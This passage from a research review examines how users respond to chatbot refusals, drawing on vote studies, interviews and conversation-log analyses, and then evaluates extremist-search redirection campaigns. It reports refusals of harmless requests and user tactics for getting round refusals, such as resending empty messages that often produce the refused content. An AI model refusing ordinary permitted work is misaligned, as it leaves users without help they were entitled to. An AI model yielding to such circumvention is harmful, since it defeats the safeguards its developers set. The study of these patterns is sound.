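| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

An ethical disclaimer is a form of warning. One example includes a statement that the model does not encourage gambling, then gives the betting formula the user wanted. Voters accepted disclaimers far more readily than refusals. Replies with disclaimers won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won 4%. The 38% in the table overstates how well disclaimers do against ordinary answers, because it also includes contests against refusals.

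Pasch counted an answer as a refusal even if it suggested a legal alternative, so the 8% covers open substitutions as well as bare apologies. Among the ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Longer refusals often contain reasons or alternatives, but he did not measure those separately, and people who compare chatbot answers tend to favour longer ones in general.

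Voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the reason was obvious. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag about 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. These unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the votes on unflagged prompts, 11% on flagged prompts and 15% on prompts about illicit activity. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

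Ethical refusals may do worse than technical ones because they imply a judgement of the user. Li and colleagues found that most of the 16 models they tested justified refusals mainly on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the person asking. They suggest that the stated reason may affect whether users revise their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase the request. They did not test this, and a vote doesn't show which of these a user would do.

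The Arena is also poorly suited to studying retries. When one model refuses, the other has often answered, so the voter has no need to ask again. Pasch excluded conversations of more than one turn, about 14% of the total, partly because follow-up messages might include attempts to get round a restriction. That was sensible for a study of satisfaction, but it removed the conversations in which a retry would appear.

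Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website, since renamed LMArena, to study competition between models. They estimated a model of how users choose whether to make a risky request and which language model they prefer, given that some will refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests.

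This suggests that strict moderation by one company could lead users to take risky requests to more permissive models. But this is an inference from preferences on a site that shows users two models side by side. Users of an ordinary chatbot would have to decide to leave, find an alternative and type the request again, and some would not bother.

### Refusals during conversations about mental health

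Interviews can show what people did after a refusal, but they rely on memory and small samples. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They also counted replies that steer the conversation to another topic as refusals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

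Some of the users came to accept the chatbot's response. One was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, and felt he was losing a friend. He later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so the advice was easy to follow. Another accepted that the chatbot was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me".

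A third user, who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance as well as mental health support, turned to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT began to deflect her questions about ritual and prayer. Gemini gave her some guidance, though not as deep as she wanted. This is displacement, but her request seems to have been harmless, so her case is weak evidence of where someone with a dangerous request would go.

Referrals to outside help failed for reasons that a satisfaction score would not show. One user avoided the 988 crisis line because she worried about her privacy and that a call might send police to someone's home. Another felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor because he already knew he could. One professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, so that they make a choice. Neither the interviews nor the survey tested whether this would lead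 more people to call.

The interviews also give a reason to doubt that hidden restrictions stay popular. One experienced user preferred outright refusals because she could tell when they were happening. She said softer replies might seem gentler to a newcomer, but regular users learn to recognise the stock phrases and then find it harder to tell what is going on. Her ranking is the opposite of the one Zheng and colleagues obtained from people who saw partial compliance once. It is one person's account, but it describes learning that a study with a single exposure could not have detected.

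Reactions to a refusal may also improve over time. Survey participants read scenarios based on news reports and Reddit posts and rated the effect of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. These ratings are guesses about how the effects would develop, since nobody followed refused users for weeks, but they fit the case of the man who was angry at first and grateful later.

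### From liking an answer to dropping a request

Kireyev reviewed earlier work in November 2026 and found that the closest studies of users had recorded either opinions or votes. Experiments can also measure what users do next. He cites work by De Freitas and colleagues, which showed that people engaged for longer when companion apps answered their goodbyes with emotionally manipulative replies. But those replies were meant to keep users talking, and an experiment on refusals would need to record whether the user's next message repeats the request.

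The ratings are a poor measure of what users do next. Zheng and colleagues asked participants ten questions about each answer, but none was about rewording the request or trying another chatbot. The closest was how likely they would be to continue using the chatbot. A high score could equally come from a user who would drop the subject or one who would keep pressing for the missing steps.

Even if asked directly, participants would have struggled to say truthfully whether they would retry, because they were only playing a part. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check whether people stayed in their roles. The tiny effect of motive on the ratings is therefore weak evidence that real motives don't matter. It may mean only that telling people to pretend has little effect on how they read an answer.

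Participants also could not reply to the answers, so those who wanted to object, explain or rephrase could only move a slider towards "frustrated". In a real conversation, a frustrated user might try three more times or close the tab.

It is still reasonable to think that people retry less when they get answers they accept more readily. A substitute may meet a harmless user's need or, if the user isn't told about the substitution, leave them unaware that anything is missing. A curious user who does not feel accused may be less likely to treat the refusal as a challenge. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said he took being shut down as a sign that he was getting too worked up, and that he then began to feel better.

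The evidence for each part of this case is incomplete. The people who rated substitute answers did not need anything from the chatbot themselves. No ratings study has compared the next messages of users who felt accused with those of users who did not. Vague answers may delay a retry only until the user tries to act on them, and they may give a determined user the vocabulary for a more precise second request. The man who calmed down was describing his feelings, and the interviews do not record what he typed next.

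A randomised test on people who wanted something from the chatbot would give better evidence, but only if the researchers could also see what those people did elsewhere. Otherwise, the researchers would count a user who switched to Gemini as someone who had stopped asking.

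## Conversation logs: what users do after a chatbot refuses

Conversation logs record the user's next message, which the rating experiments did not. Researchers outside the AI companies mostly rely on two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from the spring and summer of 2023 on a demonstration site where visitors could choose among many chatbots. WildChat comes from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models and published the conversations with users' consent.

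Kireyev used both to estimate how a refusal affects the next step of a conversation. For 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, he recorded the user's opening request, whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and whether the user sent another message. Two AI models labelled the refusals, one of them mainly as a backup. He drew two datasets from WildChat, one of general traffic and one of risky prompts. Four of the models appear in two datasets, so he made separate estimates for 19 combinations of model and dataset.

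### The same request, refused and answered

Kireyev's method relies on chance variation in whether a model refuses the same request. For example, ten WildChat conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contain the same request, word for word, for a synopsis of an invented episode of Disney's *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and answered once. Since nothing in the request explains the difference, comparing what users did next comes close to an experiment that assigns refusals at random.

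Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) provides independent evidence that refusals vary in this way. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each at a standard level of randomness. Depending on the model, 13% to 24% of the prompts drew different kinds of answer across the five attempts. Some of the apparent changes were errors by the AI model that sorted the answers, but apparent changes were far more common than when he turned the randomness off.

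How consistently a model refuses depends on the subject. When Larsen examined one of the models in detail, its decisions were inconsistent for 89% of requests for copyrighted text and for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Researchers who rely on this inconsistency can therefore learn most about borderline requests and very little about those a model always refuses.

Kireyev's sample also contains many mild requests. He kept any prompt that scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, a low threshold that the *Encanto* synopsis easily exceeded. Many of the users he studied probably had no harmful purpose.

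### Estimating what would have happened without the refusal

Word-for-word duplicates are too rare to support the whole study, so Kireyev also matched similar requests. One of his methods pairs a refused request with an answered one that has a similar moderation score, but this can pair unrelated requests. It matched a request for Python code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve because their scores were nearly the same. A stricter method also requires the texts to be close in meaning, but it discards most of the data. For the model Vicuna-13b, it produced only 61 pairs from 537 refusals.

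His main estimate uses every conversation. It depends on two predictions that a statistical model makes from the text of a request and its moderation score:

- m, the chance that the user would send another message if the chatbot answered
- e, the chance that the chatbot would refuse

For each refused conversation, he compares what the user did with m. He then checks m against the conversations in which the chatbot did answer, giving more weight to those that closely resemble the refused ones. If m is too high for them, it is probably too high for the refused conversations as well, and the estimate needs correcting. The formula is:

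effect = average of [ T(Y − m) − (1 − T)(Y − m) × e / (1 − e) ] / p

T is 1 if the chatbot refused and 0 if it answered. Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not, and p is the overall share of conversations with a refusal. This version gives the effect on conversations in which the chatbot refused. The paper's main text gives the version for all conversations, but Kireyev's worked example uses this one and reproduces his published result.

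In one of the refused conversations from that example, the *Encanto* request, m was 0.293 and the user sent nothing more. With p at 0.163, the conversation contributes (0 − 0.293) / 0.163, or about −1.8. In the conversation where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the synopsis, m was 0.371 and the user also sent nothing more. The prediction was too high, so this conversation contributes about +2.2 and moves the estimate towards zero. Averaging these contributions over all 36,410 conversations with that release of GPT-4 Turbo gives an effect of −13.4 percentage points.

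Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust because, in a large enough sample, it is correct if either m or e is accurate. It still fails if something that neither prediction includes, such as a trick of phrasing, affects both the refusal and the user's next step.

Kireyev therefore calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn his matched comparisons. In six of the 13 combinations with precise results, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between two matched requests. Four of those six are among the seven combinations that show a clear effect in the main estimate. The other two, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, show no clear effect there and reach this threshold only in the comparison that matches moderation scores alone.

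### Fewer users continue after a refusal

Kireyev excluded six combinations because they had too few refusals or too wide a margin of error. The results for the other 13, in percentage points, are:

| Model | Dataset | Change in re-engagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
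| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
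| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven combinations, a refusal clearly made users less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 points. The other six showed no clear effect. When Kireyev repeated the analysis using only his backup model's refusal labels, six of the seven clear effects stayed roughly the same size, but the effect for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8.

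Adjusting for what users had asked shrank Koala-13b's gap from 21 points to 3. For GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts, it also changed the direction of the effect. Refusals appeared to slightly increase re-engagement in the raw figures, but appeared to reduce it after the adjustment. A company that compared users who got refusals with those who got answers, without adjusting for what they had asked, could easily get the size of the effect wrong, and sometimes its direction.

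Across three releases of GPT-4, the estimated effect fell from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8. Users may have grown used to refusals, or the later models may have refused more tactfully. The releases also differed in which requests they refused. The March 2023 release refused 11% of the riskiest tenth of prompts, the November release 42% and the January 2024 release 26%. The decline could also be chance, because the three intervals overlap so much.

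The intervals for GPT-4o's two datasets also overlap, but only slightly, so the evidence that the effect depends on who is using the model is weaker than it appears from the two headline figures.

A few persistent users can strongly affect the results, as happened with GPT-3.5-turbo. Its increase of 8.2 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero after accounting for the many conversations that came from the same users. That adjustment made the margin of error more than six times as wide; without it, the increase would have been statistically significant. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the increase fell to 1.9 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

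The models with the strictest safeguards are largely missing from the table. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that it had answered too few similar requests for a comparison. Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, had too few refusals in the data for a precise estimate.

### Most returning users ask again

Re-engagement counts any further message, so Kireyev had an AI model sort the messages that followed 3,046 refusals. For comparison, it also sorted messages from 2,000 conversations in which the chatbot had answered. Leaving out empty messages, the results were:

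| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to get round the model's limits | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without asking again | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, goodbyes or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

After an answer, the category in the top row includes ordinary refinements, such as asking for a shorter version of a story, so the row does not show that people retry less after a refusal. Circumvention and complaints are better signs of a reaction to the refusal. Circumvention was three times as common after refusals as after answers, and complaints were eight times as common.

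Refusals may not have caused all of that difference. Kireyev did not match the two groups of messages by the users' first requests, and people who make riskier requests may be more likely to try circumvention whatever reply they get. The table also covers only the users who came back. If refusals drive away casual users, determined users will make up a larger share of those who remain, even if none has become more determined.

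Another 13% of the messages after refusals were empty, compared with 0.7% after answers. The share was 41% for GPT-3.5-turbo. An empty message prompts the model to reply again, and a spot check of these conversations found that the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to provide. Users of an inconsistent chatbot can learn from this that asking again may work.

Kireyev's figures for the November 2023 release of GPT-4 Turbo imply that about 14 of every 100 users would send another message after a refusal, compared with about 27 after an answer. If those 14 behaved like returning users across all the models, two would send an empty message, seven would repeat or reword the request, two would try to get round the refusal and three would do something else.

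Of the 100 people refused, 86 sent nothing more, but about 73 would have sent nothing more even after a full answer, since many people ask a chatbot one question and leave. The refusal therefore accounts for a net difference of about 13 people, not 86. That net figure may combine two opposite effects, with some users leaving because of the refusal and a smaller number staying to argue.

The 86 silent users also include anyone who tried again in a new chat. In one of Kireyev's examples, a user asked the same question twice in a month about designing a war game. The user abandoned the conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo refused and continued the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the study counted a successful retry as disengagement.

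Such cases may be common, since 93% of the conversations with that release of GPT-4 Turbo came from internet addresses that appear more than once in the data. WildChat records the time of each conversation and a scrambled version of the user's address, so researchers could count how often people take a refused request to a new chat. That count would be a much better measure of whether users gave up.

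### What other logs add about rewording

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. They used an AI model to sort the replies into those that accepted the answer, checked it or challenged it. After a refusal, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.09 times as high as after other answers, once they adjusted for differences such as topic, model and length. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.83 times as high.

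The increase in challenges was larger, at 2.93 times, when people were looking for information. This fits Kireyev's finding that complaints and renewed requests dominate the replies to a refusal, but the two findings are not fully independent because both studies use WildChat. Biswas and Lin left out every answer that received no reply, so they could not see the most common reaction in Kireyev's data, which was not replying. They also counted only replies to answers that contained a claim or recommendation. A bare apology contains neither, so many of their refusals probably came with other content.

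In a more recent study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed summaries of 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on the website of Claude, Anthropic's model. Something slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of the conversations, and the user reworded the request in 22.3% of those, or about 11% of all conversations. Most of the obstacles were vague requests, misunderstandings and limits on what the model could do.

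That makes the 11% useful mainly as a background rate. People often reword requests that weren't refused, so a study of retries has to separate those rewordings from ones that follow a refusal. Shao and colleagues identified a group of users who responded to refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority, but they don't report its size. Before sharing the data, Anthropic had also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. Determined users would be easiest to find in those conversations.

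Some studies suggest that continued conversation isn't necessarily a good sign. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students reported whether their ChatGPT conversations had achieved what they wanted. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. This difference may partly reflect which conversations the students chose to submit, and hard tasks take longer. Still, users may keep writing because they are struggling, or leave after the first answer because they have everything they need.

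A conversation that ends after a refusal is just as hard to interpret. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined WildChat conversations in which people asked for things the model could not do. Some users insisted that it could, and others changed their requests to fit its limits. When a conversation ended, the researchers could not tell whether the user had succeeded or given up.

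Counting angry replies does not solve the problem either, because it misses users who are annoyed enough to leave without replying. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared conversations from the same two public collections that Kireyev used and found that refusal rates did not differ meaningfully between types of user feedback.

### Users who move to another chatbot

These logs don't show whether users move to another service, and many people already use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that 82.4% of 170 active users surveyed had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. Content restrictions were the greatest frustration for 15.3%, second only to made-up facts. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it.

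The survey recruited mainly through online technology forums, so it overstates how many chatbots an ordinary person uses. It also included no question about what people did after a particular refusal. It does show that people like its respondents could switch chatbots with almost no effort. Visitors to the sites behind LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat were probably similar, since Kireyev describes them as mostly enthusiasts and testers.

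A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows that a single company's log can mislead. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing. About two weeks later, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

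If the user had written the report without ChatGPT's help, OpenAI's log would have shown a refusal with nothing after it, and researchers would have counted the refusal as a success. OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online, most of which had almost no audience, but there is no evidence showing whether the refusal weakened the campaign.

It is a single case, and the user was a professional with colleagues and other tools, including Chinese AI models the organisation ran on its own computers. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), that it was increasingly finding such groups using several models. This is good evidence that some determined users continue elsewhere, but investigators look for organised abuse, so their cases don't measure how often ordinary users do the same.

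### Separating substitution from refusal in the logs

Kireyev's study has no separate group for users who received safer text instead of what they requested. He classifies every first reply as either a refusal or an answer. A reply that declines and then offers an alternative can end up in either group, and he names such replies as the main difficulty in his discussion of labelling errors.

For GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, the backup model classified 82% of the supposed refusals as answers. Kireyev suggests that this version often declined softly. If so, the estimate of −1.0 for this model in general traffic may describe open substitution better than refusal, though nobody has sorted the replies to check. Larsen used a different definition, counting safety-focused redirection as refusal and classifying limited information with warnings separately as a partial answer. The same reply could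 therefore count as a refusal in one study and a partial answer in another.

For the November 2023 release of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. Long refusals have more room for reasons and alternatives, so the difference could mean that offering a substitute keeps people in the conversation. But the evidence is weak, because the intervals overlap and long refusals may occur on different kinds of request. The users who stayed may also have been trying to get the original material.

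Researchers could adapt the method to study substitution directly. Suppose a model sometimes answers the firework question with only an apology, and sometimes adds a list of safety standards and questions for a supplier. Researchers could compare users who received each reply to nearly identical requests, using the same predictions and corrections as before. They would need to label separately whether the reply declines, whether it offers something else and, to distinguish open from silent substitution, whether it admits leaving anything out.

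Researchers would also have to count retries, circumvention, questions about the alternative and silence separately, instead of using a single measure of re-engagement. They would then have to check whether the user makes the same request in later conversations.

To measure whether safer text reduces retries, researchers would need to divide the number of retries by all conversations, including those in which the user sent nothing more. Suppose nine of 100 users retry after a bare refusal and three others send a different message. When safer text replaces the refusal, nine of 100 still retry, but nine others ask about the alternative. Among users who send another message, the share who retry falls from 75% to 50%, even though the number who retry hasn't changed.

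Researchers would need about 2,900 conversations in each group to detect a fall in retries from nine in 100 to seven in 100 by the usual statistical standards. They would need more if many of the conversations came from the same people. Kireyev's largest combination contains 5,943 refusals, so a big company could easily collect enough. He estimates that labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

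A harder problem is that newer models may not vary enough in how they refuse. Kireyev's conversations all predate the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to offer an alternative whenever it declines. If a model almost always offers one, there will be few bare refusals to compare with, just as there were too few answers from Llama-2-13b-chat. Only a randomised test could then compare refusals with and without an alternative.

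## Redirecting extremist searches: many views, some clicks, few known changes in behaviour

In 2015, several years before chatbots began offering safer text, Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, and Moonshot, a British company that works against online extremism, started testing the Redirect Method. It used advertisements to offer safer links to people who searched for extremist material. Moonshot and its partners have since published detailed counts of how many people saw the advertisements, clicked on them and asked for help, but very little on whether those people kept looking for extremist material.

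### From a keyword to a video or a counsellor

A campaign has three parts, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method*, an entry in a European Union collection of prevention practices. The organisers choose indicators of risk, usually search terms. They write advertisements that appear when people search for those terms, and select the content the advertisements link to.

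The list of search terms determines who sees the advertisements. For a US campaign in 2019, Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, used 17,134 terms related to white supremacism and 85,327 related to Islamist extremism. They tried to leave out people who were only curious. According to the Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism*, a search for "The Turner Diaries", a white supremacist novel, did not trigger an advertisement, but a search for "Turner Diaries PDF" did, because the searcher apparently wanted to read the book, though a historian might want to read it too. Moonshot acknowledges in *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec*, its account of a Canadian campaign, that a Google search does not reveal a person's intent.

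In the US campaign, the advertisement appeared just above the ordinary search results and led to videos by former extremists and other speakers the audience might trust. Organisers mostly choose existing videos, including some not made to counter extremism. Early advertisements had ambiguous titles such as "The Truth About Jihad" and "Fight for Your Culture?", so some people may have clicked without realising that the videos would argue against their views.

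Later campaigns often openly advertise a counselling service. One recent advertisement in New Zealand began "Feeling overwhelmed?" and offered a free, confidential conversation with someone who would not judge. Moonshot says messages like this, about stress or loneliness rather than ideology, work better than other public health messages with people viewing violent content.

Both versions leave the original search results in place. Someone can watch a former neo-Nazi describe leaving the movement, then go back one page and download the novel. The Redirect Method therefore tests whether people will accept an alternative when what they wanted is just further down the same page.

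### From showings to clicks to conversations

Four campaigns have published enough figures to follow people through at least the first two steps:

| Campaign | Times shown | Clicks or redirected visitors | People who contacted a service | Contacts per 100,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | Over 200,000 | About 4,500 (about 2%) | Not part of the campaign | – |
| Facebook pilot, 2019–20 | 57,523 | 2,288 (4.0%) | 25 | 43 |
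| Ontario and Quebec, 2021–22 | 44,508 | 786 (1.8%) | 22 | 49 |
| New Zealand, 2025 | 178,717 | 4,174 (2.3%) | 8 | 4 |

In the Facebook pilot, people in the United States and Australia who searched for any of 191 terms, such as "heil hitler", saw a prompt. It warned that the terms might be associated with dangerous groups and linked to Life After Hate or Exit Australia, which support people who want to leave extremist movements. Gizmodo Australia reported that 25 of those who clicked went on to have a conversation with one of the two organisations. That is 1.1% of the clicks and 0.04% of the prompts.

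Moonshot judged the pilot "broadly successful". It had a stake in the result, since it had helped to invent the method and, according to the summary of Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme*, Facebook had contracted it to carry out the evaluation. It did caution that the 4% click-through rate was not directly comparable with the lower rates of ordinary advertisements.

The Facebook prompt was a warning as well as a redirection, so some users may have read it, felt uneasy and abandoned the search without clicking. The published counts would not distinguish them from people who ignored the prompt and carried on. The counts are also of prompts rather than people, so one person who searched for neo-Nazi groups 50 times could account for 50 of the 57,523.

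The Canadian campaign also tracked whether people used the service it advertised. For six months, Moonshot ran advertisements on Google and YouTube offering free counselling to people looking at violent far-right or incel material. (Incels are men who define themselves by their lack of a sexual partner, and parts of their online culture are violently misogynist.) Of the 786 people who reached the counselling websites, 22 (2.8%) started a conversation. Four of the 22 formally registered and worked with a service for several months, and some others received online counselling without registering.

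Moonshot could trace only 8% of the 786 to the most worrying material. It counted 26 who had been watching influential incel channels and 39 who had searched Google for high-risk terms. The rest had come from searches, videos and pages that were presumably less extreme, or that reached people Moonshot knew less about.

The New Zealand programme is the newest of the four and the least successful at producing contacts. Moonshot's *Somewhere Trusted to Turn* (March 2026) reports that after 4,174 clicks, only 759 people used the support website, and eight of them asked for help. The audience was different, since about half of the Google clicks came from people searching for gore. Many of them probably had no violent intentions and nothing they wanted to discuss with a counsellor.

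Moonshot's headline figure for New Zealand is larger, at 25 people "most in need" who reached a counsellor. Seventeen of them were relatives or others worried about someone else. The programme reached them through a separate set of 2.5 million advertisements. Helping a mother with a violent teenager may well be the more useful service, but these 17 cases don't show how people respond when an advertisement interrupts their own search.

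Two small groups in the New Zealand data are more relevant to chatbots. People searching for a way out of a violent or incel community saw 46 offers and clicked on five, or 11%. People whose searches suggested they were planning violence, such as one asking how to make an explosive, saw 27 offers and clicked on none. At the programme's average rate, 27 offers would have produced less than one click, so the zero is not evidence that such people can't be reached. Redirection works most easily on people who already want the help it offers, as the 11% illustrates.

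### What happened after the click

The first independent evaluation, by Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein for the RAND Corporation in 2018, covered the early campaigns that led to videos. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* gives the campaigns' click-through rates as 3.2% for advertisements against jihadist content and 2.2% for those against far-right content, compared with about 3.2% for an average advertising campaign. People who clicked watched the videos for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist.

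RAND could therefore conclude that the method puts counter-extremist videos in front of people who search for extremist ones, and that these people click about as often as shoppers do. It could not tell whether the videos changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour, because nobody had collected the data. The ADL later wrote, in *“Redirect Method” Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism*, that RAND had found the earlier deployment promising. That fairly describes the clicks, but many readers would take it to mean that the videos had changed beliefs or behaviour.

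The 2019 US campaign produced somewhat longer viewing. People who had searched for white supremacist content watched 5,509 minutes of video after more than 4,000 clicks, or at most about 83 seconds per click. Those who had searched for Islamist content watched 534 minutes, or about a minute each. The organisers acknowledged that they did not know what this meant. Viewers might have been "hate watching", and any doubts the videos raised might have passed quickly.

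The organisers also argued that the audience could have spent those 6,000 minutes on extremist content. This is possible, but it assumes that people have a fixed amount of time for the subject. A viewer who watches 80 seconds of a video, dislikes it and returns to the search results may still spend as long on extremist content as they would have otherwise.

They saw particular promise in the 224% rise in watch time for one playlist about white heritage after the mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, in August 2019. But showings of the white supremacism advertisements rose by 104% and clicks by only 59%, so the click-through rate must have fallen by about a fifth. The most likely explanation is that the news brought in many people who wanted to understand the attack and did not need an alternative to extremism. Searches for gore websites in New Zealand surged in a similar way in September 2025,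 reaching nearly eight times their usual level when people looked for footage of the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk.

RAND suggested two ways to learn more. Organisers could add a phone number or a link to a counsellor, as the later campaigns did. A person who calls has at least shown more interest than one who clicks. Organisers could also compare what people post online before and after they see a video. But people tend to search for extremist material when their interest is high, and for many of them it would have subsided anyway. Their posts might become milder even without the video, so the comparison needs a similar group who did not see it.

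### Two studies with a comparison group

Facebook was able to create a comparison group. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* (Saltman, Kooti and Vockery, 2023) describes work with counter-extremism organisations that used A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of its service to different users and compares what they do. The test compared exposure to counterspeech, meaning messages that argue against extremist ones, among a small, high-risk audience that was engaging with Islamist terrorist content. This design is well suited to finding out whether such messages change behaviour, but the paper's abstract describes only the method and not the result.

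The test also concerned messages, not search redirection. The Facebook search prompt for neo-Nazi terms is a separate model in the same paper.

A search company could test redirection by withholding the advertisement from a random half of eligible searchers and counting later searches for extremist material in both halves. It would need a large sample, because so few people click. For example, 40% of searchers might normally return to such material within a month, and watching the video might cut this to 20%, which would be a remarkable success. If only 4% clicked, the rate for everyone shown the advertisement would fall from 40% to 39.2%. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 59,000 people in each half, more than the number of prompts in the whole Facebook pilot. That number would be modest for Google, and researchers have already run a randomised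 trial of anti-hate videos with more than 73,000 Nigerian users of X.

Moonshot compared two ways of redirecting people in Indonesia who were looking for disinformation. Between April and October 2021, it placed advertisements on Google and Twitter for terms such as "Covid is a hoax". The advertisements led either to a media literacy website or to a game in which the player corrects false stories in a family group chat. Moonshot's *Advancing Media Literacy in Indonesia* (2021) reports 67,376 clicks. The website had 24,581 visitors, who stayed for an average of 26 seconds; 289 of them started a video and 72 took a quiz.

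Moonshot noted that people who played the game stayed about 12 times as long as visitors to the website. Only 781 of the 8,128 visitors to the game's opening page began to play. They spent an average of five minutes on it, and 98 finished. Some of the difference in time must come from who agreed to play, since visitors were asked for a username and ten minutes of their time before the game began.

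Moonshot then surveyed 127 people who had visited the website or game and 227 who had not, asking how they intended to respond to disinformation in future. The result was inconclusive because the two groups differed in age and education, and once Moonshot adjusted for this, too few people remained to detect an effect.

The study had problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. Moonshot did not randomly assign people to visit the site, so visitors may have differed from non-visitors in ways that it did not measure. Of the people who clicked on the survey advertisement, about 16% of the comparison group completed the survey, but only 0.6% of those who had seen the media literacy material did. The 127 were therefore a tiny and probably unusual fraction of the people Moonshot had reached. The average visitor also left the site within half a minute, so many people in the treated group had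 seen very little of the material.

Even a clear result would have shown only what people said they intended to do. People who have just played a game about checking facts know which answers the researchers hope for.

Evidence on counter-extremist messages more broadly is no stronger. Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024), in *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns*, searched nine databases and the websites of 62 organisations for evaluations of campaigns that had run in public. They found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns, all from 2013 to 2023, and seven of the evaluations came from a single project. The methods varied too much to combine the results into an overall estimate. They concluded that evidence for the effectiveness of these campaigns remains limited. An earlier review they cite reached a similar conclusion from mostly theoretical or experimental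 studies.

Of the 25 campaigns, 21 targeted Islamist or jihadist extremism and only two targeted the far right alone, so the review provides little evidence about the audience for the Facebook prompt. It also excluded programmes that consisted only of one-to-one messaging. The counselling version of the Redirect Method is closer to those programmes than to a video campaign, and might do better or worse than the campaigns reviewed.

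### An unvetted messenger

Redirection can also fail because the organisers send people to the wrong place. In autumn 2020, Moonshot and the ADL ran a campaign for people in the United States who were searching for armed groups. One of the videos they chose was by Beau of the Fifth Column, a popular YouTube presenter whose beard, calm voice and shed full of camping gear made him look like someone the audience might listen to. In the video, he discussed the suspicion that armed Black men face from the police and called on people of all races to work together.

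In February 2021, Moonshot received an anonymous complaint about the presenter, whose real name is Justin King. The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* reported that he had a history of supporting anarchism, had written in 2017 that people must be capable of greater violence than those who would oppress them, and had a criminal conviction. Many people also considered some of his statements antisemitic. King denied being an antisemite or an extremist. He said he saw a stateless society as an ideal and was not the kind of anarchist who throws rocks at the police.

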